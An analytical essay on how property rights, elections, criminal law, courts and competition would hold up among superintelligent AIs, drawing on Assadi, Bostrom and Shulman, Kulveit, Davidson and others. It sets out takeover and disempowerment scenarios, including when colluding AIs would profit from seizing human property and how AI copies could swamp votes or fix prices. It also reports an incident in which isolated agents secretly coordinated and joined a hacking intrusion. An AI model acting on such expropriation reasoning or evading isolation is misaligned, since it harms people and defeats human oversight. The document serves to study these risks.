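Each AI has to compare what it would gain from robbing humans with the risk of being robbed later as a result. In the earlier example of collusion, ten AIs that each own 8% of the world's resources take the humans' 20% and end up with 10% each. An AI that values every unit equally gains if

10 × (1 − p) > 8,

where p is the chance that the precedent later costs it everything. The theft therefore pays if p is below 20%. If humans owned only 1%, each AI would start with 9.9%, and the theft would pay only if p were below 1%. With an equal division, the limit on p is always the same as the human share.

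Any damage to the economy lowers the limit on p. If the theft makes everyone a tenth poorer, robbing the people who own 20% of the wealth is profitable only if p is below about 11%, and robbing those who own 1% is never profitable. Assadi's main evidence for such damage is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. The Russian economy collapsed, partly because of war, and Lenin retreated from the policy. But the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner at once, so their failure is weak evidence about a theft that stops at a clear boundary.

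The value of p therefore depends on whether AIs could agree on a new boundary and trust one another to keep to it. Assadi considers three possibilities:

- **One AI owns everything.** A single dominant AI would have nobody to reassure. Assadi thinks this would take an intelligence explosion in software and puts the chance of one at 5% to 10%, well below Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60%.
- **Only agents with superhuman skill at coordination own property.** Assadi replies that AIs can't fully understand even their own networks, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Large differences in skill also don't usually lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his stock.
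- **Only AIs own property.** Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans, since alliances could equally well contain both. Denying AIs any rights might itself unite them, as slavery united slaves in revolt.

The ice-cream seller is a weak example because he and Amazon share a government that is stronger than either. The argument about coordination is better. If AIs have to judge one another by past behaviour, as people do, an AI that robbed humans would look dangerous to the others. If they can verify that another AI respects the property of all AIs but not of humans, p could be close to zero, and even 1% of the world's resources would be worth taking. Nobody knows how well AIs will be able to verify this, but the more capable they become, the less humans should count on them being unable to do it.

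The third boundary also seems easier to agree on than Assadi allows, since a human is usually easy to tell from an AI. The boundary would be harder to apply if most property belonged to companies with both human and AI shareholders, or if people had merged with machines. The precedent argument would therefore be stronger if development were slow and mixed, and much weaker if one group of similar AIs suddenly leapt ahead.

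### Three cases of property under unequal power

Some weaker groups have kept their property for a long time. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. The princes were useful to Britain because they governed large territories cheaply and supplied troops. British annexations had also helped to provoke the rebellion of 1857, after which the Crown promised to respect its treaties with the princes. Soon after independence, the princes gave up their states in return for guaranteed payments from the Indian government. India abolished the payments in 1971, when it no longer needed the princes' cooperation.

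The Cherokee lost their land although they had done much of what the argument for integration recommends. They had signed treaties with the United States, taken up its farming methods and adopted a written constitution. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government drove most of the Cherokee out anyway in 1838, and thousands died. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off the land, and argues that the expulsion harmed American interests because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. But it did not make American settlers doubt one another's titles to land. The settlers excluded the Cherokee from their system of property rights, and property within that system stayed secure enough for the economy to grow quickly.

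In Portugal, by contrast, the damage did spread. The Inquisition pursued merchants of Jewish descent, whose wealth made them attractive targets, and used the confiscated assets to look for more victims. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The seizures continued anyway, because the Inquisition kept the proceeds while the country's merchants bore most of the loss, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. A precedent of theft can therefore do great damage without deterring anyone, if the losses fall on people other than the thief.

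Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the differences in ability between these groups were tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Still, the princes were safest while Britain needed them, and settlers wanted the Cherokee's land more than their cooperation. Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have been in the colonists' interest in Tasmania, where a small, isolated population suddenly met a far more advanced society. Assadi guesses that AIs would be most likely to rob humans in a similar situation.

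### Owners of old capital

Humans could also lose their economic power without anyone breaking the law. Beren Millidge, in an essay on who will own capital in an AI economy, compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats became minor players within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries, even though they had controlled politics and owned most of the capital when industry needed enormous investment.

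One reason was that the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Landowners could have invested in these, but much of the growth came from new firms that started small and reinvested their own profits. Landowners also knew too little about industry to charge manufacturers as much rent as they could have paid, so manufacturers kept some of the gains. Investors in companies run by AIs would face both problems, and would find it even harder to supervise managers who think faster than they do.

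Millidge points out that even small losses of wealth to newcomers compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each economic generation, they have half of it left after 69 generations. Faster growth makes these generations shorter. Suppose instead that owners keep their existing capital, but half the return on everyone's capital goes to new AI owners. Each time the economy doubles, the humans' share falls by a quarter. After five doublings, they own 24% of an economy 32 times as large, which makes them 7.6 times as rich. After 20 doublings, they own 0.3% but are more than 3,000 times as rich as they were at the start.

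Millidge therefore expects people's living standards to rise while their control of the economy shrinks, at least for a time. But people could become less able to afford goods whose supply can't grow. Hanson mentions sea views, which richer neighbours could buy up. The supply of energy and land on Earth might be limited too. If their prices rose in line with the whole economy, humans could afford 24% as much of them after the economy had doubled five times and 0.3% after 20 doublings. Rising prices could then put the things people need to live out of their reach, even if property rights were fully enforced.

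Some forecasts assume that human owners will do much better. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, describes a future in which people who invest wisely end up owning galaxies. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that this assumes, among other things, that everyone will respect property claims forever, however large, and that AIs will own little. If AIs can own capital, he expects them to get the best returns and eventually control nearly all of it.

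Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, as a one-time distribution carried out gradually. This would give everyone, including people who own nothing now, a stake in the new kinds of capital. But people could not defend a claim to an asteroid themselves, so the claim would have value only if the AIs that reached the asteroid honoured it.

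Governments could slow the dilution by taxing AIs and redistributing the money, for as long as humans controlled those governments. AIs that gained political power could also tax human property until little was left. Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger that humans would tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies or immigrants who can't vote that heavily, because it would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Humans could rely on the same restraint from AIs only while AIs benefited from trading with humans.

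Giving AIs property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, and Assadi too, gives them a reason to defend the legal system but also lets them accumulate capital sooner. Their greater wealth may not make theft more likely. By the earlier calculation, ten AIs that already own 99% of everything would risk a lot to gain very little by taking the last 1%. Humans might then be safest from theft if they own too little to be worth taking, provided it is still enough to live on.

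## What today's institutions assume about their members

Property is one of many institutions that depend on facts about human beings. Election laws don't need to forbid voters from making a million copies of themselves, because no voter can. Punishment, courts, contracts and competition policy rely on similar facts, many of which would not be true of AIs. Some institutions would then fail outright, with obviously absurd results. Others would keep their offices and procedures but stop serving their purpose, perhaps for years before anyone noticed.

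### Elections and copied voters

Elections let people choose and remove their rulers without fighting. Giving each person one vote works partly because new voters take years to raise and don't reliably obey the people who raised them. A party can urge its supporters to have more children, but those children can't vote for about 18 years, and many will then vote for other parties.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of minds. Suppose one party leads another by 55 million votes to 45 million, the law also gives a vote to every running instance of an AI, and the losing party has one AI supporter. The party needs just over 10 million more votes. If it doubles the number of copies every day, it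 has enough after 24 days, when there are 16.8 million. If running a copy for long enough to vote costs a dollar, victory costs about $10 million. The other party can copy its AI supporters too, in which case the party that can afford more computers wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

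*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests one remedy, which is to make anyone who creates copies share a vote with them. The 16.8 million copies would then have one vote between them. This works well for exact copies, but copies that live different lives may come to disagree. If they never get their own votes, millions of different minds could end up sharing one vote. If they get votes after 18 years, a party can copy its supporters now and collect the votes later. It could also train new minds that agree with it but aren't copies of anyone.

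Governments could instead limit reproduction, through quotas or by requiring creators to post a bond that covers the new mind's needs. Shulman and Bostrom think we would accept such limits for ourselves if people could produce a baby every few minutes. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated human minds, objects that licensing would create either a huge disenfranchised majority of unlicensed copies or an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, to enforce such limits, society would need to monitor privately owned computers powerful enough to house a mind.

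Restricting the vote to humans would solve the copying problem, but it might wrong the AIs it excludes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's, and argues that excluding her from politics plausibly wrongs her. If there were billions of Emmas, equal treatment would give them control of taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy both sides, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Humans might find 0.01% of all resources at least 90% as good as having everything. The main difficulty would be making such a deal last once humans were a tiny minority.

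Welfare payments have the same weakness as elections. A fund of $1 trillion a year gives 100 million people $10,000 each. If 900 million AIs also qualify, each recipient gets $1,000. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but it is too little to keep a human alive.

### Punishment without a body

Criminal law deters people by threatening them with something they fear, and prison also keeps dangerous people away from their victims. Both purposes assume that the offender has one body, which the police can find, and will still be the same person at the trial.

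In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI speed up their home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the instance that approved the connection.

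Finding the right instance may not help either. Suppose an AI steals $1 million for a goal that it shares with all its copies. The police have a 50% chance of catching it. If they do, they delete it and the group pays $100 to start a replacement, so the group's expected loss is $50. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created the group. If the group keeps the stolen money either way, a fine on its shared resources would have to exceed $2 million to deter the theft.

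One argument for holding copies of an AI responsible for each other's crimes is that we already hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies may be more alike than a person and their younger self. A copy that split off before the crime could still object that it did nothing. A group of copies could also spread itself across several countries, so that no single government could seize enough of its resources to matter.

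Punishing individual instances would not work at all against such a group. Fining the group could still work if courts can identify and seize its resources.

### Courts and legislatures at machine speed

Courts settle disputes and legislatures revise the rules. Both are slow partly by design, so that people have time to gather evidence, hear the other side and appeal. Their slowness is tolerable as long as the world does not change too much before they finish.

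If a legislature takes a year to pass a law on AI and capability doubles every year, the systems in use when the law takes effect are twice as capable as the ones its drafters studied. If capability doubles every month, they are 4,096 times as capable. At that rate, a harmful business could grow 64-fold in the six months a court takes to stop it.

Bostrom and Shulman apply the same reasoning to wars, revolutions and mass seizures of property. If a country has one such upheaval a century and AI makes history run 100 times faster, someone who lives 80 years has to survive about 80 of them. They conclude that human security would require peace and economic protections far more stable than any that exist now.

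AI could speed up the institutions themselves. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to be subject to law, use it for their own ends, and write, interpret and enforce it. AI can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and produce opinions like a judge's. But Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. If the same model drafts a contract, argues a dispute over it and decides the case, a mistake the model habitually makes is likely to go unnoticed.

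Human judges might keep the formal right to review AI rulings without deciding anything in practice. A judge who must approve 10,000 rulings in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, without anyone intending harm.

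The alternative is to slow the AIs down. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, which gives people time to think. A law could make large and irreversible actions wait for a human decision. This works only if everyone has to wait, and a country racing a rival would be reluctant to delay itself.

### Contracts and treaties between readable minds

People make contracts and treaties because they cannot see one another's intentions. Each side keeps its plans and its lowest acceptable offer private, and relies on penalties in case the other breaks its word. AIs that could inspect one another's code would have less need for penalties, but one AI might be able to inspect another without being open to inspection itself.

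For example, a seller's AI might accept as little as $60 for something worth $100 to the buyer. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on about $80. But if the buyer has stolen a copy of the seller's AI, the buyer can test offers on the copy, find that it accepts $60, and then offer the original the same amount. The contract is valid, yet the buyer gets the whole gain from the trade. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could do worse by experimenting on a copy to find its psychological weaknesses and then using them against every other copy.

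They also describe two replacements that use readable minds. One is a "treaty bot", an AI that carries out an agreement, including terms that require judgement. The other is an inspector with full access to a private computer, which reports whether it found a crime and then erases its memory of everything else. A government could allow such an inspection without revealing its secrets.

Treaty bots work best between parties of similar ability. If two rivals build one together, the more capable rival may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. The less capable rival could instead build the bot alone and let the other check it, but only if it can build one good enough. Humans negotiating with a superintelligence might be unable either to find such a flaw or to build an adequate bot themselves.

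Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. They add that opaque AIs could be better liars than people, and that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Diplomats might therefore have to deal with some minds that are completely open and others more private than any human's.

### Competition between copies

Competition policy protects customers by stopping sellers from acting together. It assumes that separate firms want different things and have to communicate to form a cartel.

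Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. If each firm keeps undercutting the other, the price falls towards zero. If both firms instead let copies of one AI set their prices, each copy can predict that the other would match any cut, so both charge the monopoly price of 50 and each firm earns 1,250. A regulator would still see two companies, and they have not made the kind of agreement that cartel laws generally prohibit.

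Regulators could judge firms by their prices instead of looking for an agreement, though it is hard to know what a competitive price would have been. They could also treat all firms that use the same AI to set prices as one firm. But if most companies rent their AI from three or four developers, regulators would then be treating most of the economy as three or four firms.

Even counting the sellers in a market requires a decision about what a copy is. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which 16 AI providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software carried out 64 tasks for eight customers. The simulation ran under three sets of rules:

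- Each copy is a new supplier that owns its skills and keeps its earnings. The market has 40 participants.
- Each copy is extra capacity that the original provider licenses out. A temporary worker with no account does each task and disappears, and the provider collects the payment. The market has 24 participants.
- Each copy is a successor that inherits its original's commitments but not its money. Original and copy share the duty to do a task, and whichever does it gets paid. The market again has 40 participants.

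The AIs did exactly the same work in all three runs, but a regulator would count 32 suppliers under the first set of rules and 16 under the second. Apparent competition would therefore depend on how the law defines a copy. Every task succeeded, so the simulation provides no evidence about who would pay if a shared duty went unfulfilled.

Limits on political donations have a similar problem. A cap of $1,000 per donor does little if an AI can divide $10 million among 10,000 copies. Bostrom and Shulman list campaign finance among the laws that may need revision because they assume that people are bad at coordinating. Better coordination could also help governments regulate cartels, so it is unclear whether governments or cartels would gain more.

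### When rulers stop needing people

AIs could not threaten an election by copying themselves if only humans could vote. But elections also depend on the losers giving up power, and one reason they do is that governments need people to work, fight and pay taxes. If taxes on people's work provide 70% of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget. If AI does nearly all the work and taxes on AI companies provide 98%, the same strike threatens at most 2%. With robot soldiers and police, a government would no longer need people to fight or enforce its laws either, so it would have less reason to give up power after losing.

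Kulveit and colleagues develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capability and without any AI seizing power. Competition would lead companies, governments and individuals to replace people with AI, one task at a time, and each system would lose a reason to serve people:

- **Markets.** Companies respond to people partly because they need workers and pay them wages, which the workers then spend. When AI does the work, this source of influence disappears.
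- **States.** Governments that no longer depend on citizens have less reason to look after them. Politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, for the drafting, and even for explaining what the law is.
- **Culture.** A set of beliefs that made people unproductive or killed them used to die out along with its followers. Once AIs produce most culture and do most work, harmful beliefs can spread without that penalty.

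Losses in one system can cause losses in the others. For example, if people came to believe that handing power to AI was admirable, they might vote for laws that let AIs control more of the economy. AI companies could then spend more on promoting that belief.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that such states have little incentive to look after citizens whose labour they do not need, and that governments should pass the tax before they lose their own incentive. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics, which suggests that people could live comfortably without political power, at least while their rulers chose to be generous.

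### What the critics reply

Davidson, the most detailed critic, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would stop earning wages, but points out that humans would still own capital by default. Their AIs could invest it for them, and governments could tax AIs' income. People with money would also decide which culture to pay for. Because the process would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared, with help from very capable AI.

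Davidson sees how most citizens could lose their influence, but his main objection is that he doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose theirs if their AIs were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who would be few enough to coordinate. He guesses that a scenario in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A related objection, from an online discussion that shares the paper's title, *Gradual disempowerment*, is that shareholders today often have little idea what their companies do but still receive much of the profit.

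Kulveit and colleagues respond to Davidson's essay in a comment thread, *Also very rough response*. They argue that capital and taxes both depend on the state, and that this dependence becomes more dangerous without wages. Someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. They also doubt that consumers would control culture, because culture shapes what consumers want.

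They also expect formal power to separate from real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or what it spends. A government's AIs might similarly serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If the AIs of a republic obeyed that person instead, it would have become a dictatorship.

But one reply in the thread points out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and that later British kings gave way knowing what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an AI takeover followed by a series of surrenders than a gradual loss of control. Davidson also asks why leaders would not notice that an AI was serving the institution against them and change its goals.

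Davidson's argument about leaders is more convincing, since it is hard to see why people with truthful advisers and the power to change course would all give up that power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some might accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a century and then let their AIs take over. If enough leaders did so, the rest would have to compete with them. This is possible, but only if many powerful people care little about what happens after they are gone.

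The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would happen to everyone else. Davidson agrees that ordinary competition could lead states to stop serving most of their citizens, without a coup. Elections, parliaments and courts might continue while a small group of owners and officials, or no human at all, made the decisions. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) questions the scenario's premise that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might provoke unrest or strict regulation first, while governments still needed their people.

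### Institutions designed for AI agents

Recent proposals replace some of these assumptions and keep others. The most developed is the "A-corp" of Arbel and colleagues, a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts requires a secure digital certificate that links the act to a human owner, who can be held liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

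Owners can't foresee everything their AIs do, so the A-corp is also meant to deter the AIs from breaking the law. AIs need money and computers to pursue their goals, and they would hold these through the A-corp. Its managers would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs, and A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, so a fine would set back those goals no matter which copy broke the law.

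The A-corp doesn't assume that an offender has a body, but it still assumes human ownership, secure property and courts strong enough to collect a fine. It would not deter an AI with hidden computers, or one that expected to overpower the courts. A poorly funded A-corp would also have little to lose. If it has $10,000 and can make $1 million by fraud, the threat of losing everything may not stop it. Arbel and colleagues think too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them.

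*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes dividing legal personhood into separate rights and duties and giving each AI only those that are useful in its situation. For instance, an AI might be able to sign contracts and be sued, but not vote. No one would then have to decide whether an AI is "really" a person. The proposal still assumes a community with the authority to assign these rights and duties, and a superintelligence might not accept that community's decision.

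The July 2026 hacking incident shows how easily AI agents can develop rules of their own. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them joined the intrusion into Hugging Face.

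Törnberg proposes seven principles for AI institutions, including contestable authority, independent judgement and human control over goals, and applies them to science. Peer review assumes that papers take effort to write, that researchers care about their reputations, and that reviewers think independently. But AI agents can produce papers in bulk, change identity and make the same errors as each other. Törnberg would therefore require the agents' operators to earn credits by reviewing before publishing, and would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator that submits 1,000 papers would have to supply 3,000 reviews.

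Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage careless reviews or collusion, and wants to test rival sets of rules on matched groups of agents. The proposal no longer relies on an agent's reputation, but it does rely on an identifiable human or organisation that can be held to account for what the agent does. That reliance makes sense for today's agents, but much less for a superintelligence that nobody operates.

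*One Person, One Bot* (2025) keeps the human electorate and gives each citizen an AI delegate that votes on every bill. Citizens gain nothing by copying their delegates, because each is still allowed only one. But the system assumes that the delegates represent their owners faithfully, or at least make different mistakes. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill, 60% of citizens on each side use the same model, and that model wrongly votes against the bill for one in ten of its users who support it. The vote in favor drops about 3 points to 48.9%, and the bill fails. Each citizen's delegate has still voted once, so the error can't be detected from the count.

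All of these proposals still assume separate individuals who can own things, owe things or cast votes. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for a similar assumption. It argues that their list of adapted rights is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and that the categories behind such rights will not survive an intelligence explosion. If minds can merge, split and share memories at will, a law that gives each individual one vote or one bank account may have no individuals to apply to.

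## How far social theory can predict a society of superintelligences

If many of today's institutions would not work among AIs, others would presumably replace them. We cannot predict which institutions those would be from the number of superintelligences alone, just as we cannot predict whether a country is a democracy from knowing that it has 50 million people. Even a very simple model, in which two agents interact repeatedly, allows a wide range of stable arrangements.

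### The folk theorem

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both defect. But suppose they play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction, the discount factor, is below 1 if the players are impatient or the game might end.

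Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player that always cooperates gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down.

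Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Constant defection is stable whatever δ is, because nobody gains by cooperating alone. Very unequal arrangements can also be stable. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on and each get 1 a round. B would prefer equal treatment, but 1.5 is better than 1, and neither player gains by breaking the pattern if δ is at least about 0.85.

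Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, repeated play can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. By Tennenholtz's theorem, programs that read each other's code can sustain a similar range of payoffs in a game played only once.

Faster minds may widen the range of stable arrangements. If an AI values the future 10% less for each year of delay and deals with a rival once a year, its discount factor δ from one dealing to the next is 0.9. If they deal every day, δ is about 0.9997, and arrangements that would collapse under annual dealings become stable.

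The theorem does rule out any lasting arrangement that gives a player less than the player could get by refusing to take part. In this game, that minimum is 1. For humans dealing with superintelligences that could take everything, the minimum may be close to zero. In that case, the theorem is compatible with people owning a great deal or almost nothing.

### When the rules or the agents change

If theory permits many social orders, history might show which ones agents tend to choose. But past patterns can fail when somebody changes the rules, for reasons the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976.

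His best-known example was the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when people predict inflation correctly, and falls by half a point for every point of inflation they did not expect. If they expect 2% and get 6%, unemployment drops to 3%. A government that noticed this pattern might aim for 6% inflation every year. But once it did, people would soon expect 6%, and the pattern would no longer hold. Unemployment would return to 5%, with inflation still at 6%.

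Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as what people want and what technology can do. This approach may not work for superintelligences, which could redesign their own goals and abilities. For example, Assadi's evidence that seizing property discourages other owners from investing comes from people, and AIs might react differently.

Patterns can also stop holding while the agents are still human. The model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues) used a few facts about each country to forecast political instability two years ahead, and was more than 80% accurate on data from 1955 to 2003. But *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period its makers had used to test it, and was relatively poor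 afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and models of armed conflict and nonviolent protest had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If they can change within a decade or so among people, a model fitted to people seems unlikely to stay accurate once a different kind of mind arrives.

### Smarter agents and early accidents

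The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge found when writing science fiction that an author cannot work out exactly what a much more intelligent character would do, because an author who could would be just as intelligent. A society of superintelligences might use contracts or forms of organisation that nobody has thought of, and we can't estimate how likely these are because we can't describe them.

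Vinge's point is about predicting specific choices. An amateur who plays chess against the best program cannot predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win, because the amateur knows the program's goal. Someone who did not know whether the goal was to win or to lose could predict neither the moves nor the result.

Accidents early in a society's history can matter as much as its members' abilities. In a simple model, an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The first draw moves the share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who knows the rule can't predict the final share at the start, but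 can predict it quite well after a few hundred draws.

AIs might settle on a shared currency or way of resolving disputes if each newcomer prefers whatever most others already use. Forecasts would then become much better once the first few choices were visible, but by then the arrangement might already be hard to change.

### What long-range forecasting studies found

These arguments suggest that forecasts of social change decades ahead should be poor, but there is little evidence on whether they are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most could not be scored. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method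 to compare their forecasts with. The record therefore doesn't show whether long-range forecasting works.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is the best direct test. The researchers scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also did so for particular borders changing or regions seceding. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

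They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average scores for the 25-year forecasts were:

| Forecaster | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predicts the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
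| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second row uses the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, but the experts on nuclear weapons still beat it easily. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, however, expertise made no difference, and as the forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

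Tetlock and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions. The samples were small, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. The results also depend on the events of a single quarter-century. The experts on nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because there was no such war, but a war would have reversed that result.

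Social scientists did less well on faster-moving questions. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments on trends in the United States, such as political polarisation, racial bias and life satisfaction. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of data and forecast each of the next 12 months. On average they were no more accurate than three simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. They clearly beat all three models on only one of the 12 trends. In the second tournament, 120 teams had six more months of data and clearly beat all three models on five trends. The forecasts covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which was unusually hard to predict, but the arrival of superintelligence would presumably be a bigger shock.

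Together these studies suggest that experts can sometimes predict events decades ahead if they understand a slow process with a few known causes. Building nuclear weapons is such a process, since it takes years and needs particular materials and skills. The process by which AIs would adopt rules among themselves is not much like this. The studies also asked what states would do, and every forecaster could safely assume that states would still exist.

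### Hanson's society of copied minds

Robin Hanson is much more optimistic about predicting such a society. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of emulations, or "ems", which are human minds scanned and run as software. Hanson takes standard theories, mostly from economics, and works out what they imply once workers can be copied. In a passage quoted in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says he starts with "expectations, rather than … hopes or fears". He asks what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, because it is hard to know how to change the future without knowing where it is already heading.

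His central prediction is that most ems will earn barely enough to pay for the energy and hardware they run on. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Whoever makes another copy gains $4 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition among them brings the wage down to about $1. This argument assumes very little about psychology. It applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, provided that nobody restricts copying and customers do not care which copy they hire.

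Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes two other predictions. Most ems would belong to clans with billions or even trillions of members each, and these clans would all descend from about 1,000 original people. The economy would double at least once a month, whereas today's takes about 15 years to double. After two years of monthly doubling, it would be about 17 million times as large.

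The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson often argues from how ordinary people behave, although only a tiny, carefully chosen group would be copied. Caplan thinks employers would probably choose humble workaholics with almost no private life, which would make most of the detail in Hanson's book roughly the opposite of what would happen. Caplan reports in *Hanson's Predictions* that Hanson said most of the predictions would survive these criticisms and issued a challenge to check five pages chosen at random.

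They could both be right about different parts of the book. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, the book covers wages, city sizes and law, but also mating and conversation habits. Selecting unusual people to copy would barely change the argument about wages, but could easily change how ems choose partners.

A more relevant criticism comes from a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), which considers the book too conservative to deal with later eras in which stranger minds may dominate. Ems begin with human memories, friendships and ideas about fairness, so Hanson can use what social scientists know about people. A superintelligence that a company trained from scratch might share few of these traits. In that case, predictions that rely only on competition and cheap copying might still hold, but many others would lose their basis.

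### Bostrom on wages and capital

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* uses the same kind of economics but doesn't require AIs to resemble people. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary written for an online reading group, the chapter assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, there is little regulation, and property rights are well protected.

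Wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes. If a machine can do someone's job for $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay that person more, even if they need $5 an hour to live. Capital, which includes the AIs, earns all of the income. People who own capital become very rich, and those who don't depend on charity or redistribution.

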